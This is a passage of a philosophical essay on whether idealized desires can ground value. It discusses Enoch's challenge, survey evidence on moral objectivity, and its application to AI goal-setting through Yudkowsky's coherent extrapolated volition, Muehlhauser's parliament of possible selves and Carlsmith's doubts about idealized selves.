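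However, a theory can allow for error without idealizing. Hubin holds that only people's actual basic desires give them reasons, and on his view the gullible Gil is wrong to think he has a reason to buy the useless bodybuilding course. The possibility of error counts against a theory on which every desire gives a reason, but it doesn't favour idealized desires over actual basic ones. To show that idealized desires are better, Jurjako needs cases in which people are wrong about what is worth wanting *for its own sake*, as the woman who longs to marry her sweetheart seems to be.

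Jurjako also appeals to surveys. In 2008 Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley found that intuitions about the nature of morality vary between people and even within one person, and Jennifer Wright and two colleagues found the same in 2013. In the later study, about 51 percent of participants classed the rightness of first-trimester abortion as a moral issue and 41 percent as a matter of personal choice. Jurjako concludes that ordinary people are not clearly committed to independent moral facts.

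*Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?* (Sun 2026), part of an exchange about Jurjako's book in the journal *Prolegomena*, questions what surveys about moral objectivity measure. Researchers often describe two people who disagree about a moral issue and ask participants whether both could be right. A participant who says yes may only mean that the act is wrong in some situations and permissible in others, which a realist can accept. Sun notes that participants are more likely to say one side must be mistaken when the act is seriously wrong, such as robbing a bank or selling children. It would be odd if the seriousness of an act changed people's views about whether morality is objective. But the pattern makes sense if participants are thinking about different situations, since it is hard to imagine one in which selling a child would be permissible.

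Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, replies that neutral results would be enough for his purposes, since he used the surveys mainly to challenge Enoch's claim that people presuppose independent facts. But if the answers don't reveal what people presuppose, they can't show that people don't presuppose such facts. Jurjako adds that newer studies, designed to draw out more reflective judgements, have not found clear objectivism either. Even these studies concern morality, though, and someone could believe in objective moral facts while thinking that her own good depends on what she wants.

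Enoch's premise therefore remains unproved. But the subjectivist hoped to show that her theory best explains our practice, and she hasn't shown that either.

### Kauppinen's explanation of the practice

Kauppinen explains the practice without attributing any theory of value to the people who engage in it. He thinks we defer to desires based on good acquaintance because choices based on poor acquaintance don't satisfy us for long. The couple's friends may simply have noticed that people who buy farms after a summer holiday often regret it. Kauppinen bases his case for idealizing only on the practical trouble it helps us avoid, not on how the practice arose.

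This account also explains why we idealize in different ways for different purposes. Taking an impartial spectator's point of view helps us get along, while relying on experienced and unprejudiced critics helps us get more pleasure from art. Kauppinen imagines a pop star, Lady Giga, who dresses with great flair but is mean to her assistants. Good critics would endorse admiring her and an impartial spectator would not, so she is aesthetically but not morally admirable.

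But the prophets raise a problem for Kauppinen too. Villagers might find that following drunken prophets leads to feuds and following fasting ones does not. They would then have a good reason to listen only to the fasting prophets, whether or not God exists, but it wouldn't follow that religious duty consists in what those prophets sense. Similarly, a practical reason to defer to informed desires is not by itself a reason to think that value consists in them. Kauppinen could reply that if there are no independent facts about value, a point of view that solves our problems is the best standard of correctness we could have. But if people had believed in independent facts all along, he would be proposing to change how they understand value.

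### What Enoch leaves open

Enoch exempts revisionary proposals of this kind from his argument. An atheist could similarly say that believers are wrong about God but that their customs are worth keeping, and propose that from now on "required" should mean whatever an ideal prophet would sense as required. The fact that believers mean something else by the word would not be an objection to his proposal.

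Enoch concedes that a revisionist about value is "in better shape" to justify idealizing by appealing to our practice. She can admit that people were wrong to think their informed desires tracked independent facts, yet keep the habit of consulting those desires because it is worth keeping. But Enoch denies that she can justify idealizing by claiming that it makes our responses more accurate about value.

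Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories as revisionary in this sense. Enoch officially concludes only that idealizing theories are unlikely to be able to justify their idealization unless they are revisionary, so his conclusion does little damage to these four, who are among the best-known idealizers. They still have to show that our understanding of value needs revising and that the revised version is worth having.

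The 2026 exchange shows how hard this may be for moral reasons. Sun asks why we should keep the concept of a moral reason if we decide that nothing matters independently of our concerns. Jurjako also considers the objection that we could revise our view of colour because nothing important depended on it, whereas reasons without independent authority might not be reasons at all. He replies that moral rules would still help social creatures live together. He suspects that our moral practices would survive the discovery, though he knows of no studies on the question. Revising our view of a person's own good would probably be easier, because few people need pineapple to be good for them whether or not they could ever like it, while many want cruelty to be wrong whatever anyone feels about it.

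Enoch limits his conclusion in other ways too. He allows that an idealizing theory might still be the best theory overall, even without a good rationale for idealizing, if its rivals have worse problems. He doesn't argue for realism, because people's belief in independent facts could explain their practice even if that belief were false. He thinks theorists who idealize should explain why, whatever their subject, but he allows that those who study colour or beauty may have an answer that theorists of value lack. For instance, if people don't assume that beauty is independent of our responses, a theorist of beauty could appeal to ordinary practice without facing the problem of the prophets.

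Rawls's theory of justice passes Enoch's test. Rawls holds that the principles of justice are those people would choose in what he calls the original position, where they do not know their own wealth, talents or religion. This idealization is meant to make the choice fair, since people who don't know whether they are rich can't tailor the rules to benefit the rich. It can't be meant to give the choosers a more accurate picture of their lives, because it takes information away. Rawls can therefore explain why the idealized choice matters without assuming that it tracks independent facts about justice.

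Fairness is a normative notion, however, so someone who wants to explain everything normative in terms of our responses can't use this rationale. Jurjako is less ambitious, since he says in his 2026 replies that he does not try to analyse rationality in entirely non-normative terms. He could therefore say that rational responses count because they are rational, much as Rawls says that choices in the original position count because they are fair. But he would then be explaining reasons in terms of a normative notion that he leaves partly unexplained.

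## Extrapolated human preferences as a goal for AI

Railton and Lewis used idealized desires to explain what value is. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied them to the practical question of what goal people should give an AI far more capable than they are.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Handing Fred box A would give him what he asked for without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, meaning that Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means using a model of their mind to work out what they would want after improvements such as this gain in knowledge.

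CEV applies several improvements to everyone at once. The AI models people as knowing more and thinking faster and better. It also models them as more like the people they wish they were, so a man who wishes he were less jealous is modeled as less jealous. Because people form their views in the company of others, it models them as having "grown up farther together". It also takes into account their wishes about how they should be extrapolated.

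*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines "everyone" as all living human beings, including young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, but not animals or the dead. If most people would want to protect animals after learning more, their extrapolated wishes will already include protecting them. But the same argument would support extrapolating only the programmers' wishes, since the programmers might also turn out to want everyone else's wishes to count. Arbital therefore justifies including all living people by appealing to fairness and to the hope of giving people less reason to fight over the AI.

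A commenter on the page doubts that this choice is obvious enough to prevent a fight. A rich person might want to weight people by their current influence, and a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the project might need.

The word "coherent" concerns what happens when extrapolated wishes differ. If nearly everyone would want to survive but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI keeps people alive and does nothing about toppings. A strong, settled wish of 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60 percent, so this differs from majority voting. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to forbid something than to require it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake,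 for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Later in the same essay, he worried that building in such rules would make it too hard for people's extrapolated wishes to replace them. He meant CEV only as a starting point, from which extrapolated humanity could choose a different system. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely. Arbital adds that CEV is much too difficult a goal for anyone's first attempt at a powerful AI.

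People's extrapolated wishes could also agree on something terrible. Arbital considers the possibility that 90 percent of people, however well informed, would happily own artificial people as slaves. Its proposed safeguard is to let the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of people's extrapolated selves that would ignore everyone else if it had the power. If they reject the new result too, the AI shuts down. Someone who thought the right answer was whatever humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out to be would have no reason to include this veto.

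### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that people's actual desires would make a dangerous goal for a powerful AI. People's desires are inconsistent, and satisfying one person's can frustrate another's. The AI might also find that the easiest way to satisfy everyone is to rewire them to want only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend extrapolating people's values, in the hope that this would make them simpler and more consistent. They leave open which method of extrapolation to use and why to use it, and the second question is close to Enoch's.

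Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson also compared CEV with ideal advisor theories. An AI may have to extrapolate each person's wishes before it can combine them, and the result looks much like Railton's advisor. But Muehlhauser and Williamson think the two have different purposes. An ideal advisor theory defines what is good for someone, so it must give a plausible answer in every case. Extrapolation only has to help an AI find out what is good for someone, accurately enough for the future to go well.

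They consider four objections from Sobel's 1994 paper. Two concern the amnesia model. After regaining the memories of all the forgotten lives, the advisor might no longer be able to judge those lives fairly, or might go mad. Sobel also objects that a person's advisors at different times would give conflicting advice, and that an advisor used to a nearly perfect existence might think the actual person better off dead.

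Muehlhauser and Williamson borrow an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing in different directions, and let some of them vote and trade in a parliament. This gives the AI a way to settle conflicting advice, and no member needs amnesia because none has to live all the lives. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the parliament may not help with the last objection, since the members might all look down on the actual person. They also admit that no member could compare their own life with every other, and that most members of a randomly chosen parliament might be mad.

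Yudkowsky replied that living a life doesn't always make someone a good judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think taking it an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that version's craving to count as a reason to give him heroin. This seems right, but whoever excludes the addict from the parliament needs some standard for deciding which versions to exclude.

The voting rules matter too. In Bostrom's original proposal, members bargain against the background of a lottery in which any of them might become dictator. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in this. Suppose 1 percent of members really want to create a hell for everyone else, while the other 99 percent would all create heaven. If heaven is worth 1 to the 99 percent and hell is worth −100, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to them, so they would do better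 to give the 1 percent everything in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky was describing a parliament of different people, but one person's possible selves could face the same problem if a few of them hated the rest.

The parliament combines the wishes of improved selves, so it doesn't answer Enoch's question of why improved selves should count. Muehlhauser and Williamson do not discuss this objection. Their distinction between defining the good and finding it is more useful than the parliament. If there is something to find, better conditions may help the AI find it. But if the AI is looking for what an ideal advisor would want, the parliament only estimates the advisor's wishes, and we would still need a reason to think that those wishes make anything good.

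### Fred's plan to kill Steve

Yudkowsky also describes a harder case than the diamond. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people. An AI looking inside Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason he gives. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve wouldn't help Fred, even setting aside the harm to Steve. There are at least three ways to explain why the wishes Fred would have without his hatred should count.

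Perhaps killing Steve would be bad for Fred whatever he wanted, and hatred stops him from seeing this. Enoch would then have no objection to consulting the calmer Fred, who is a better judge. But this requires a fact about Fred's good that doesn't depend on his wishes, and extrapolation would have to bring him closer to seeing it. We can check a watch against other clocks, but we have no independent way to check an extrapolation against Fred's good. We trust the extrapolation here partly because we already think the murder would be bad for him. Suppose Fred admired ruthless people and wished he felt less pity. Making him more like the person he wished to be might turn a passing impulse to kill Steve into a settled plan. If his good doesn't depend on his wishes, we should conclude that extrapolation had failed.

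Or perhaps killing Steve is bad for Fred *because* the calmer Fred would reject it. Yudkowsky comes close to this view when he says that all he can do is take the reply he would give after such improvements and "call it the right answer". Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents a theory of this kind as a way to preserve the idea that people can be mistaken about what is right. Enoch's challenge applies directly, since the theory has to explain why the calmer Fred's wishes determine what is bad for him and the angry Fred's do not.

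A defender could answer that Fred wants to become the calmer man. This reason comes from Fred's present attitudes, as Enoch thinks a subjectivist's reasons should. But the answer covers only the changes Fred already wants, and it doesn't explain why his wish to be free of hatred should outrank the hatred, which is also his. Hubin faced a similar question when he let people's values cancel their conflicting desires. The defender's answer also implies that if Fred instead wished to be rid of his pity, killing Steve might be good for him.

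A third possibility is that consulting the calmer Fred is just a sensible way to decide when nobody is sure what is good for him. Fred can change his mind later if he waits, but he can't undo killing Steve. Yudkowsky offers reasons of this kind for CEV as a whole. He thinks programmers deserve no larger say than anyone else, and he fears that our descendants will find some of our ordinary practices as shocking as we find racial segregation. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are sincerely afraid of ruining the future. He would not want them to build their present beliefs into an AI, so he thinks he shouldn't build in his own.

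These are moral and prudential reasons, and CEV's supporters can say so openly, much as Rawls could appeal to fairness. If the supporters aren't trying to explain what value is, Enoch's objection doesn't apply to them. Someone who thinks a person's good is independent of that person's wishes could still support CEV as a fair way to choose an AI's goal. But supporters must show that CEV is fairer or safer than the alternatives. Caution gives Fred a reason to wait, but it gives an AI less reason to *carry out* the calmer Fred's wishes, especially if the AI would be doing something irreversible. Appealing to regret isn't enough either, because a Fred who had lost his pity might regret letting Steve live.

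### Carlsmith on the authority of idealized selves

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that idealized selves are poorly suited to be an authoritative standard of value. He had leaned towards the view that things are valuable for a person because that person would value them after idealization. Carlsmith mostly asks which idealization to use, whereas Enoch asks why anyone should idealize.

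He imagines a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a particular slot. They could make the robot smarter and check that the instruction stayed the same, but they wouldn't need to idealize it, because they could read its values directly from the slot. Human beings have no such slot, and their wishes conflict. Idealization is supposed to turn those wishes into definite values, so we can't check a method by comparing its results with definite values we had beforehand.

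Carlsmith thinks that to be fully informed he would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines a version of himself with such a brain, "galaxy Joe", who recommends a world of tiny mirrored machines. The machines probably aren't conscious, and galaxy Joe can't explain their appeal to ordinary Joe. Ordinary Joe is drawn to a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing it would be a ridiculous mistake. This is an extreme case of Loeb's problem, since galaxy Joe knows far more than ordinary Joe but can't make him care about the machines. Ordinary Joe would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but he would also agree if he were successfully brainwashed.

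We need a way to tell learning from brainwashing. Information alone may not be enough, since people who learn the same facts in different orders could end up with different values. Someone who knew every fact would still have to decide which of two conflicting wishes to give up. Carlsmith concludes that there may be no single answer to what a person would value if idealized.

Ordinary Joe could choose the method of idealization himself, but he may be undecided about that as well, or choose badly. Letting his idealized self choose is circular, because we need a method to know which idealized self to ask. Requiring the idealized self to approve of the method that produced him doesn't help either, because a brainwashed man may approve of his brainwashing.

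Carlsmith also thinks the view makes people too passive. Suppose a woman believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. When she asks what to do, the answer is whatever she would do in her current situation. She has no better-informed self left to consult, so she has to decide.

Carlsmith proposes that people treat their idealized selves as possible advisors and choose how far to defer to them. A friend was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self. Carlsmith trusts an imaginary ghost of himself that can see any place or time but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it less when he imagines it building a civilization of ever stranger minds.

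Carlsmith considers the reply that different methods of idealization might lead to similar values. Even if they don't, they may rule out many values, since few of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. One commenter agreed that idealization fails as a definition of the good but defended it as a rule of thumb, by which people could improve themselves in small steps, with each improved self approving the next. Carlsmith found this reasonable. The commenter admitted that it works best at the start, when people are escaping obvious dangers, and that hard choices about values soon return.

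Another commenter rejected a wager in favor of deferring to our idealized selves. According to the wager, we gain by deferring if different methods lead to the same values, and supposedly lose nothing if they don't. The commenter objected that people with firm convictions could lose something they care about. Someone else asked whether idealization might serve as a temporary theory until we understand morality better. Carlsmith once thought so but now doubts that "just idealize" is a clear enough instruction to follow in the meantime.

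Carlsmith was writing about how people should relate to their own values, and his proposal is harder to apply to an AI that acts for everyone. Ordinary Joe can ignore galaxy Joe, but if an AI acts on what everyone's extrapolated selves agree about, its designers have already decided how much authority those selves have. Yudkowsky's rule that distant selves should find it easier to forbid than to command would make it harder for galaxy Joe to fill the world with mirrored machines. But galaxy Joe also objects to the puppies, and if enough other people's distant selves agreed with him, the rule would help him stop anyone from creating them.

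In a later online debate, a critic argued that extrapolation is circular if it includes moral knowledge, and that if it includes only ordinary facts, whether the result is good remains an open question. A defender replied that people already accept some improvements, such as getting enough sleep, and that CEV only continues with changes they would endorse. Another participant did not object to this as a practical plan that people with different values could support, but saw no reason to treat its result as uniquely right. This participant expected the result to depend on arbitrary details of the method, but knew of no obviously better option.
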